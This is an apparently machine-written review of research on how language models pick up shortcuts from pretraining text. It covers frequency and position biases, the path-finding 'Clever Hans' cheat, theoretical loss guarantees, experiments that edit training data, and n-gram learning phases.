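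Repetition is another source of cues. If 10,000 web pages carry the same notice, each copy adds to the loss, and the first few words are enough to predict the rest. A model that has memorised the notice may then complete a deliberately altered version with the familiar ending. Repetition is also weak evidence of truth. In an evaluation that Gordon and Van Durme describe, people judged 480 claims that a program called KNEXT had extracted from text. They found claims extracted only once less acceptable than those extracted two or more times, but further repetitions made little difference. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that counts might be more informative if they included only distinct references. Ordinary pretraining includes every copy unless developers remove duplicates first.

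Finally, topic, style, author and claim are often correlated. A page's spelling and layout may indicate whether it comes from a medical journal or a forum for people who distrust doctors, which helps predict what it will claim about vaccines. Such a cue would become a shortcut if a model gave different factual answers to the same question depending on the style it was written in.

The signs of a text's source can be very subtle. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained networks to identify which of several web datasets a single passage came from. The datasets all come from Common Crawl and were filtered in similar ways, but the networks still did significantly better than people, using differences in formatting, vocabulary and content. A classifier trained on the original datasets could also use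 a language model's output to identify which dataset the model had trained on, so the language models had learned these differences.

Language models can also learn faster when their training includes the source of each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) demonstrated this by putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from the words in the address. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also steer the finished model's behaviour. These experiments show that models can use source information, but they don't show how often it leads an ordinary model to a wrong answer.

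### What a huge corpus changes

Marty and colleagues tested their compression account only on small networks and pictures of digits, so its application to web text is an inference.

Suppose that the limits from the invented example of the bird photographs, 3,600 and 980,000 examples, applied to tasks in a corpus of three trillion tokens:

| How often the task appears | Examples in the corpus | Rule with the shortest description |
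|---|---|---|
| Once per billion tokens | 3,000 | Simple shortcut |
| Once per 100 million tokens | 30,000 | Robust rule |
| Once per million tokens | 3,000,000 | Rule that uses the source |

On this account, a model could stop relying on simple shortcuts for common tasks but still use them for rare ones. The same model could also have enough data to make subtle signs of a text's source worth learning. More text of the same kind would help with the rare tasks, but it would also make the model more likely to use those signs.

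Real tasks overlap more than the table implies. A model that has learned from common sentences how "not" works can use that knowledge in a rare task, so it needs fewer examples. Marty and colleagues similarly argue that a pretrained model has already learned part of the robust rule before fine-tuning, so it may need less data to learn the rest. But a model can also reuse source cues across tasks. Recognising a forum's style helps it predict that forum's posts on every topic.

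*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a related idea on language models. Each training corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test measured how a model divided probability between the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that matched the frequencies in the corpus would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model tested, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, and models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution.

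A compression account would predict this, because a model can learn a consistent false rule as compactly as the true one but has to memorise random errors one by one. Krestnikov then tested the explanation more directly by making the false rule longer. The rule added a number to one of the steps, taken from a table of 1 to 64 entries. If models preferred shorter descriptions, their preference for the correct solution should have grown with the table. Instead, that preference fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov concludes that the idea of compression motivated the experiments, but that the experiments did not establish compression as the mechanism.

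The result about consistent errors matters more for web text than the dispute over its cause. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to 43% when the model could learn which wrong answer would accompany each problem. Misconceptions that a community repeats in the same form are closer to this case than to random error, so training may do little to remove them from a language model.

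### Teacher forcing and the path-finding experiment

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as the implicit standard for transformers, the usual design for language models. After training, the model continues from its own output, and critics have long objected that small errors would accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%.

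Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, identified a different problem, which arises during training. They gave models a graph in which several paths, or arms, lead away from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. Here is a small example with two arms:

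- 5 → 12 → 40 → 8
- 5 → 7 → 33 → 21

If the goal is 21, the answer is 5, 7, 33, 21, which a person can easily find by working backwards from 21. Under teacher forcing, however, the model is already given 5 and 7 when it has to predict 33, so it only needs to look up the connection that begins with 7. It can find 21 the same way. Only the choice between 7 and 12 requires the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup rule the Clever Hans cheat. They trained several models on 200,000 graphs, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different design. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same size they chose the correct arm only about as often as chance, which is 1/d for a graph with d arms. To confirm the explanation, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first step. In almost every setting, the models followed that arm to its end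 nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

With d arms, the lookup rule leaves a loss of log₂ d bits per graph, or 1 bit for two arms, so a better solution would still lower the loss. That solution is hard to find because the model must trace the whole arm backwards to choose the first step, and a mistake at any stage usually makes the answer wrong. If each of four stages had ten candidate operations, only one of 10,000 combinations would work, and a partly correct one would bring no improvement. The model could have learned the stages one at a time from the later tokens, but the lookup rule already predicts those tokens.

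Two training changes supported this explanation. When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the path ran from goal to start, every step became a simple lookup and even models trained from scratch learned the task. When they replaced the preceding answer tokens with uninformative ones, which made the cheat impossible, models solved some of the easier graphs but could not even fit the training data for most of the others.

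This shortcut is unusual because its cue is part of the correct answer, not the question. It works whenever the model is given the correct first step, and fails when the model has to choose that step itself. More data of the same kind does not help. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens with stories, where a model might learn to write a plausible resolution from a given backstory without learning to plan the backstory in advance. They did not test this.

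### Replies to the path-finding experiment

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that models fail to learn the original task with standard training, even on graphs with nine nodes, but found that small changes make it learnable. In one version, the goal could be any node on the arm instead of always the last. In others, the training graphs varied in length or had branching arms. Models could then learn to trace short stretches before long ones. These changes left the lookup rule available for at least some tokens, so Frydenlund argues that the models had failed mainly because they lacked easier versions of the problem, and that blocking the rule is unnecessary.

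This weakens the case for expecting the same failure in web text, which contains problems of varying length and difficulty. But none of Frydenlund's methods worked reliably as the graphs grew. Some models also failed to trace an arm after correctly identifying one of its ends, which suggests that the task is hard for reasons other than planning.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed the training objective instead. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training the model to predict the next two tokens at once raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. The model can't look up the second token from the first, because the first is not yet in its input. The researchers also tested branching trees, where every step requires a choice and the lookup rule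 does not work. On these, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings.

The advantage extended to some other problems. On a logic task called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with training on seven tokens at once. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Some leading models, such as DeepSeek-V3, already use a form of multi-token prediction, so not all pretraining relies on next-token prediction alone. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains on mazes and Sudoku from a method that makes the model predict several steps ahead internally before it writes a token.

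Next-token training can also succeed on the original kind of graph if the model learns the graph in advance. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a model on all the connections in one very large graph, and on full paths to some of its endpoints. The model then found paths to endpoints for which it had seen no full path. It had arranged the nodes internally so that their positions reflected distances across the graph, although no training example stated those distances. The researchers could not fully explain why. Pretraining is similar in one respect, because the model also stores many separate facts in its weights. The failure may therefore depend on whether the relevant facts are in the weights or only in the prompt.

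There is some evidence about how far ahead models look in ordinary text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used simple linear predictors to guess a model's upcoming tokens from its internal activity while it continued passages from The Pile, a large text collection. The predictors became less accurate with distance. In all three models tested, they did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequencies. More complex predictors might have done better, and a model can plan a topic without having chosen particular words.

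### What the lowest possible loss guarantees

In principle, predicting one token at a time does not prevent a model from capturing a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b given a) × P(c given a and b).

The average next-token loss reaches its minimum only if the model's probabilities are correct in every context that can occur. A model that reached this minimum would also reproduce plots, proofs and arguments with the right frequencies. A shortcut that gives the wrong probabilities in any possible context keeps the loss above the minimum. Web text is so varied that it contains counterexamples to many shortcuts, which a small labelled data set may lack.

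This argument is a strong reply to the claim that next-token prediction makes shortcuts inevitable. But the true distribution of web text includes reporting bias and repeated misconceptions, so a perfect model of the text would reproduce them. The argument also doesn't cover how a model answers questions that never occur in the text. And removing a shortcut that rarely fails lowers the average loss very little.

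Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show that the remaining excess loss is larger where many next tokens are plausible. In their simplified model of a network's last layer, the excess loss late in training is roughly proportional to the number of equally likely continuations, so a context with 100 of them has about 100 times the excess loss of a context with one. Storing the probabilities accurately also takes more capacity when there are more plausible continuations. The excess loss need not come from shortcuts, but because of it, a guarantee about the minimum doesn't automatically apply to a trained model.

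### A theorem about long-range structure

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a guarantee that doesn't require the loss to be at its absolute minimum. They consider a distinguisher, a checker that examines a passage and the k tokens after it and flags violations of some rule, such as an ungrammatical sentence or an invalid step in a calculation. Its advantage, α, is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags real ones.

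The central step of the proof uses such a checker to improve the model. Multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by e^−α, and rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to one, lowers the average next-token loss by at least

α²/(4k).

If a checker has an advantage of 0.1 over windows of 10 tokens, the correction lowers the loss by at least 0.00025, measured with natural logarithms. A slightly larger network can include the checker and make this correction itself. So if training a slightly larger network fails to lower the loss by that much, no checker within the size limit can have so large an advantage. This test doesn't require knowing what the checker would look for. Cao and Vempala prove that trying two network sizes is enough to find a model of this kind with a probability of at least 90%.

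This implies that a next-token predictor can learn more than local patterns. If a shortcut caused frequent errors that a small checker could detect, the model could still reduce its loss. The theorem guarantees much less about rare errors, because the advantage is an average over all positions in the text. An error that a checker flags at one position in a million gives an advantage α of about one in a million. The model size the theorem allows grows with 1/α⁴, which is then about 10²⁴. A much smaller model might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

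The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest loss available to a network of a given size. Gradient descent did not find it in the path-finding experiment. A simple checker can tell whether a path ends at the goal, and with two arms the models' answers failed that check half the time, so their loss could have been much lower. The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time while updating a memory, but not transformers. It also compares the model with real text only on passages from the training distribution, so it does not cover out-of-distribution tests.

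### Generative and discriminative training

Most classifiers studied in the theory of shortcuts are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given each label, then picks the label under which the input is most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. Because it has to predict the whole input, it must keep learning after it finds one easy cue for the label.

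Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on four image data sets and one text data set, training every model from scratch. The generative classifiers did best on all five out-of-distribution or minority-group tests, but by widely varying margins. On Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious cue for the type of bird, their worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, against 32.9% for the best discriminative method. On CelebA, where a person's gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, their worst-group accuracy was 69.4%, against 68.9%.

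In the text data set, CivilComments, the model has to classify online comments as toxic or not. The generative classifier was a small language model that read a label and then predicted the comment. It was 61.4% accurate on the worst group, against 58.1% for the best alternative, but only 79.8% accurate on ordinary test examples, against about 90%. The researchers also measured the gradients during training. Majority examples soon contributed almost nothing in the discriminative model, as gradient starvation predicts, while both majority and minority examples continued to contribute in the generative model.

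Language models may still be subject to gradient starvation even though pretraining also requires them to predict whole texts, because people usually give them a question and ask for the answer, which is the discriminative direction. Li and colleagues tested the difference by moving the label from the beginning of each comment to the end, so that the model learned to predict the comment and then its label, much as a language model reads a question before it answers. Learning to predict the comment did not make the label prediction more robust. The model's accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same kind of model trained to predict only the label.

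That comparison involved one data set and a model with tens of millions of parameters, so it does not show that pretraining on trillions of tokens has no benefit. Generative classification also isn't always better. In a simulation with one core feature and one spurious feature, the generative method relied less on the spurious feature when the core feature was very consistent, but did worse than the discriminative method when the core feature varied more. A language model could in principle classify generatively by comparing how probable the question is after each possible answer. This requires a separate calculation for each answer, which is feasible when the only options are "toxic" and "not toxic" but not when the question is open-ended.

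## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Theory predicts which cues a language model should pick up from web text. Researchers can test these predictions by training the same model on versions of the text that differ in one respect and checking whether its shortcuts change. Comparing finished models is a poor test, because models trained on different text usually also differ in size, design and training method. Repeated pretraining is expensive, so nearly all the controlled experiments use small models, artificial text or a short stretch of a longer training run.

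### Comparing the sizes of countries

Chan and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. Their models had to complete sentences such as "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but the web corpus they drew on mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times. A model could pick the more frequent name, pick by position in the prompt, or compare the true areas. Asking about each pair in both orders separates these strategies:

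| Strategy | Answer to "France and Brazil" | Answer to "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more frequent name | France | France |
| Pick the first name | France | Brazil |
| Compare the areas | Brazil | Brazil |

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch. Each model read about a billion tokens twice. Models this small do not learn the comparison from web text alone, so the researchers mixed in sentences that gave the right answer for pairs of countries. These task examples made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the text. The researchers trained three models on each mixture, with different random starting weights, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 200 steps.

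At each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression to predict which country the model would choose, whether or not the choice was correct:

P(model picks the first country) = σ(b + w₁ × log(mentions of first / mentions of second) + w₂ × log(area of first / area of second))

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and the mentions are those in the text the model has read so far. With the counts for the whole corpus, the two base-10 logarithms for "France and Brazil" are 0.50 and −1.19. Both change sign for "Brazil and France", while b stays the same. So b captures a preference for a position, w₁ a preference for frequent names, and w₂ a preference for large countries.

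To measure how much each strategy mattered, the researchers removed its term from the regression, refitted it, and recorded how many percentage points the regression's accuracy in predicting the model's choices fell. They call this the drop-one accuracy. It probably understates the importance of frequency and area because the two are correlated, so when one is removed, the other can partly replace it. It also describes the pattern of a model's answers, which may not match the computation inside the model.

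### Frequency first, then position

With all four mixtures, the models began by picking the more frequent name. This phase peaked at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. With 0% or 0.01% task examples, the models then chose by position for the rest of training. With 0.1%, the position phase was shorter, and the true areas began to affect their choices at around step 2,500. With 1%, the models skipped the position phase and began comparing areas within the first 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the drop-one accuracy for area was 18 points.

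The correct method therefore appeared only above some threshold between 0.01% and 0.1%. At 0.01%, the text contained about 100,000 tokens of task examples, or roughly 5,000 sentences, for 23,220 pairs of countries to compare. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports similar thresholds for learning facts, in both the share of the text that contains them and the size of the model.

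A model could have passed the test by memorising every pair. To check this, Chan and colleagues trained a model with 1% task examples but left out a random fifth of the pairs. The true areas came to matter about as much for the missing pairs as for the pairs it had seen, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. But the test used the same sentence pattern as the training examples, so it doesn't show that the model could answer a differently worded question.

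### Why frequency works, and what happens without it

The correlation between a country's mentions and its area is 0.62 on logarithmic scales. If both followed normal distributions on those scales, the more frequently mentioned country would be larger in about 71% of pairs.

This explains why the rule beats chance, but probably not why the models used it. The frequency phase was just as strong in models that saw no task examples and so had little opportunity to learn that frequent names belong to large countries. A simpler explanation is that models early in training give common words a higher probability in almost any context, which happens to be a useful shortcut on this task.

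Chan and colleagues tested the role of frequency directly in another set of models, all trained on data with 0.1% task examples. In the ordinary mixture, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. They then selected web passages that mentioned each country about equally often and balanced the task examples too, which reduced the ratio to 11. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and the correct method emerged earlier and more strongly than with any other combination. Balancing only the task examples left a strong frequency phase. The same pattern held when the models compared countries' GDP.

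It did not hold for a third task, deciding which of two people was born more recently. In that task, the frequency phase was strong when the task examples had a Zipfian distribution and weaker when they were evenly distributed. Chan and colleagues suggest that the task examples mattered more because the web text mentions people much less often than countries.

In models trained on ordinary text, the preference for frequent names also persisted after its phase of training had ended. Late in training, these models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

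### Why would position replace a better rule?

The test includes both orders of every pair, so always choosing the country listed first, or always the one listed last, gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. Models that switched from frequency to position therefore switched to a worse rule. Chan and colleagues propose that in each phase the model uses the predictive feature that is easiest to learn at that point, and that each later strategy eventually reduces the loss more than the one before. This fits the change to comparing areas, but it fits the change to position only if position is a useful cue elsewhere in the text. Without task examples in the training text, keeping a good rule for comparing countries did almost nothing to reduce the loss, so a habit learned from other text could displace it.

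Other experiments confirm that training data can create such habits. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on sequences in which the right answer always matched the first, middle or last item. The choice of position affected which positions the models learned to prefer. The paper notes that the position biases in natural text are unknown.

A model's design also affects its position preference. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes two models trained to recall lists. A recurrent network, which produces its output one item at a time, had a strong tendency to start with the first item, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere. Changing the text may therefore weaken a position preference without removing it.

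### The same phases in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues then looked for these phases in OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers published the training text and many checkpoints. The four models have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on about four to five trillion tokens, without any added task examples. The researchers tested 26 checkpoints of each model.

When comparing countries' areas, all four models first relied on frequency, then on position. The 1B and 7B models never learned to compare areas. The 13B model began to do so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. Final accuracies, from the smallest model to the largest, were 60.9%, 64.7%, 74.4% and 84.5%. The two smaller models had scored higher early in training: the 1B model reached 66.7% after 5 billion tokens, and the 7B model 68.0% after 17 billion. Those early scores are close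 to what the frequency rule alone should achieve.

The researchers also tested the 32B model on nine comparisons involving countries, US states, universities, films and people. Each comparison had two variants, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller, making 18 in total. After 9 billion tokens, choosing the more frequent name was the leading strategy in 15 of them. These included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. This supports the idea that the model at first tends to produce common names regardless of which item the question asks for.

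Later phases varied by task, and some tasks skipped a phase, but the order was mostly the same. After 84 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the 32B model chose the person named second in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. Even at the end of this stage of pretraining, it chose the first university in 37.2% of pairs when asked which had more students.

The first public checkpoint of the 1B model comes after about 3 billion tokens, when part of the frequency phase may already be over, so Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of its training. Frequency led from step 200 on in seven of the nine tasks. True value appeared to lead in the other two, but the researchers attributed this to noise because the 1B model did poorly on both even after full training.

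The phases also appear in OLMo-2, so they are not limited to small models or artificial examples. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the OLMo-2 results don't show that name frequencies cause the phases at that scale, because nobody retrained the model on text with different frequencies. They also caution that tasks with a different structure may not follow the same phases.

### Experiments with invented biographies

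Chan and colleagues conclude that flattening the distribution of names could make learning more efficient, but an earlier experiment complicates that advice. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall, then made no progress for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals.

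This plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. (Chan and colleagues misreport this result as showing that balanced data shorten the plateau.) Seeing a few people repeatedly probably helps a model develop a general mechanism for looking up facts by name, which it can then use for everyone. After the plateau, even frequencies were better, because a model trained on uneven data takes longest to learn about the people it rarely sees. Zucchet and colleagues got the best results by training on a small group of people first and then on everyone. Flattening the frequencies may therefore help most once a model has learned how to retrieve facts.

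Invented biographies also let researchers set the strength of a spurious correlation. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) linked surnames to attributes such as birth city. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers chose the attribute at random. At ρ = 0.9, guessing from the surname would be right slightly more than 90% of the time.

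As ρ rose, the models recalled facts less accurately, even about people in their pretraining text. One likely reason is that when the surname already predicts an attribute, memorising the individual fact does little to improve a model's predictions. The researchers had fine-tuned the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but the models did this less often at high ρ. Their false answers were also harder to detect, because most detection methods look for signs of uncertainty and these answers were confident. Models with 100 million to a billion parameters all showed the same decline.

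It is reasonable to guess a stranger's birth city from their surname when the correlation is that strong. It is a mistake to state the guess as a fact, or to let it override a fact given in the text.

### Word order or grammar

Changing one kind of sentence in the training text can change which rule a model learns for another kind. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit every training question. The shortcut moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the shortcut turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

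The training text also contained statements that the models only had to copy. All 50 models learned the shortcut when none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", but most learned the correct rule when all of them did. The statements never showed how to form a question, so their effect must have been indirect. Qin and colleagues argue that sentences with a clause in the middle are hard to predict from neighbouring words alone, which pushes a model to represent their grammatical structure, and that it can then use that structure in questions too.

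When the training text mixed both kinds of sentence, the outcome depended partly on chance. Models trained on identical data from different random starting points all scored 100% on the in-distribution test. On the out-of-distribution test, the models whose behaviour had settled scored close to either 0% or 100%, while others fluctuated between the two rules throughout training. Model size also matters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when 90% of the relevant data favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. A single run can therefore mislead researchers about the effect of a change in the text.

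In an older experiment, *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of text. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one task, sentences with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Test sentences had only one of the two features, so the model's predictions showed which one it had used.

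Most of the models, including many trained on little text, could learn the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label. But when a surface feature was also available, the models trained on up to a billion words generally used that instead. Only the 30-billion-word model consistently preferred grammar, and it still often chose the surface feature. Pretraining on more text also made the surface preference easier to correct. The billion-word models switched to grammar when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the surface feature. Those trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the million-word models never switched completely.

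This was early evidence that a model can represent the right feature long before it tends to use it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the public model was also trained on a wider range of sources. More text is also not always enough. In the OLMo-2 results, the 7B model was trained on nearly four trillion tokens and still chose countries by position.

### Editing documents in a real training run

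Artificial tasks leave open whether the same causes operate in ordinary web text. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested this by changing a short stretch of the pretraining of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows some behaviour at a given checkpoint, such as facts that it has just learned.
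2. Find the documents in the preceding stretch of training text that might be responsible.
3. Replace or edit those documents, return to the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training, with everything else in the same order.

In one study, researchers replaced every pretraining document that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "France" and "Paris" for the capital of France. This affected at most 4.7% of documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name prevented the model from learning those facts entirely, but changed 17% to 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

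So a model learns facts partly from names appearing together, but documents that mention only one of the names also seem to contribute. The model might combine information from several documents, or it might have learned part of the fact from earlier text that the researchers did not change. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, had found that joint mentions correlate strongly with how simply a model represents a fact internally. Because they did not change the text, they could not tell how much of that correlation was causal.

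In another study, Nadkarni and colleagues examined a shortcut based on gender stereotypes. They gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. The models were more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. The researchers then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender in documents that mentioned these professions, and retrained the models. The accuracy gap shrank in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. Biderman and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2023 by swapping pronouns late in the pretraining of a different family of models.

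This is unusually clean evidence that word associations in web text cause a shortcut, because the edited documents kept their topics and almost all of their words. However, the edits crudely changed pronouns throughout a document, including those that referred to someone other than the worker.

### Scale and side effects

For the 7B model, Nadkarni and colleagues retrained only 150 steps near the start of a run of about 930,000, so they don't know whether the effects would last until the end. Even developers can seldom afford to repeat a whole run for each change. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that they therefore often choose their mixture of training text by rules of thumb or small experiments.

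Small experiments seem to predict the order of the phases in larger models better than they predict whether those models ever stop using a shortcut. The order was much the same from 163 million to 32 billion parameters, but whether a model stopped using a shortcut depended on its size, both in OLMo-2 and in the experiments on grammar. It would therefore be risky to infer from a 163-million-parameter model that a frontier model relies on the same shortcut or would benefit from flattened name frequencies. Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on a frontier model.

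Changing the text also has side effects. To even out mentions of countries, Chan and colleagues had to choose different passages, which might mean fewer about American politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar. Some of the faster learning could come from that change of subject. Kandpal and colleagues, in a 2023 experiment described by Nadkarni and colleagues, removed 30% of a pretraining data set to test how joint mentions affect answers to a set of factual questions. Removing that much text must have changed much else as well. Small edits such as swapping pronouns avoid most of this problem, but they can't easily even out how often countries are mentioned. Replacing "France" with "Gabon" in enough documents would balance the counts and keep the topics, but it would also teach the model false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Gabon.

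## Records of training runs: simple word statistics come first

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without changing the training text. Some track an ordinary training run across checkpoints, while others count words in the text and compare the counts with a model's answers. Both methods need far less compute than repeated pretraining, so researchers can apply them to larger models and real web text, but most of the findings are correlations.

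### Predicting a word from counts

An n-gram probability predicts the next word from counts alone. A 1-gram probability is just the word's share of the text. A 2-gram probability takes account of one preceding word, a 3-gram probability two, and a 5-gram probability four. Suppose that a text of a million words contains "of" 30,000 times and "glass of" 20 times. The next word after "The boy drank a glass of" might be "the" or "milk":

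| Context used | Probability of "the" | Probability of "milk" |
|---|---|---|
| None (1-gram) | 50,000/1,000,000 = 5% | 40/1,000,000 = 0.004% |
| "of" (2-gram) | 7,500/30,000 = 25% | 12/30,000 = 0.04% |
| "glass of" (3-gram) | 0/20 = 0% | 5/20 = 25% |

"Milk" becomes the better guess only with two words of context, "glass of". The text never contains "glass of the", but the phrase is still possible. A common remedy, called Stupid Backoff, multiplies the word's frequency after the shorter context by a fixed penalty, usually 0.4. "The" follows "of" 25% of the time, so its score is 0.4 × 25%, or 10%.

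Such predictions are often good, but they fail when the decisive word lies further back. In "The boy who was allergic to milk drank a glass of", a 5-gram prediction uses only "drank a glass of", so the allergy doesn't affect it.

### The n-gram phases

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models with such counts over the course of training. They tested 1,418 model instances, each a particular model at a particular checkpoint. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern type of recurrent network). The test words came from web sentences that did not occur in the models' training text. For each word, they compared the model's log probability with the n-gram log probability.

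In every model, predictions first came to resemble 1-gram probabilities, then 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest that the researchers tested. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones got worse. Among the models that the researchers trained themselves, all on the same text, the log-probabilities that different architectures assigned to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards.

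Michaelov and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted each model's log-probabilities from three measures: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. ("Pilot", for example, is similar to the words in a sentence about airports.) The weight on frequency rose first, then fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and later both levelled off. Similarity gained some weight early in training, and that weight persisted.

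### What "up to 98%" refers to

These three measures explained the most variance in the models' log-probabilities early in training, when word frequency had its strongest effect. The peak was between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply, but it stayed at 50% or more even for the largest models.

The 98% figure describes variation across all kinds of words, and much of that variation is the difference between very common words and rare ones. It does not mean that the three measures determine 98% of a model's answers. Suppose that the probabilities a model gives to different words typically vary by a factor of about 30 in either direction. A regression that explains 98% of the variance would still typically be off by a factor of 1.6, and one that explains 50% by a factor of 11. Either error could change which of two answers ranks higher.

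A good fit also doesn't show that a model calculates n-gram probabilities. The counts describe real text, so any good predictor of text will often agree with them, whatever its method.

Larger models' match with 1-gram and 2-gram probabilities fell more than that of small models, and they gave more weight to 5-grams. The regression's fit also fell most for the largest models, which had by then begun to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models had started to use more complex cues.

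Word frequency still had some weight after the regression accounted for 5-grams. The researchers interpret this as a lasting bias towards common words. That may be right, but the extra weight is not necessarily an error, because 5-gram counts are unreliable for rare sequences and a sensible predictor would also use word frequency there.

### Earlier evidence from images and text

Work on images gave rise to the idea that networks learn simple statistics first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made three imitations of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest kept only the average value of each pixel in each class and the way pairs of pixels vary together. The other two came from image generators and were increasingly realistic. They trained copies of one network on the real photographs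 and on each imitation, then tested every copy on real photographs. The copy trained on the crudest imitation matched the accuracy of the one trained on real photographs for about 50 training steps. With the more realistic imitations, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

For the first 50 steps, the network gained nothing from details beyond averages and pairwise statistics. Refinetti and colleagues call this a distributional simplicity bias. It concerns which statistics of the data affect the network, whereas most theories of simplicity bias concern how complex the network's rule is. In their simplest example, a single artificial neuron always separated two classes with a straight line, but the angle of the line came to depend on finer and finer statistics.

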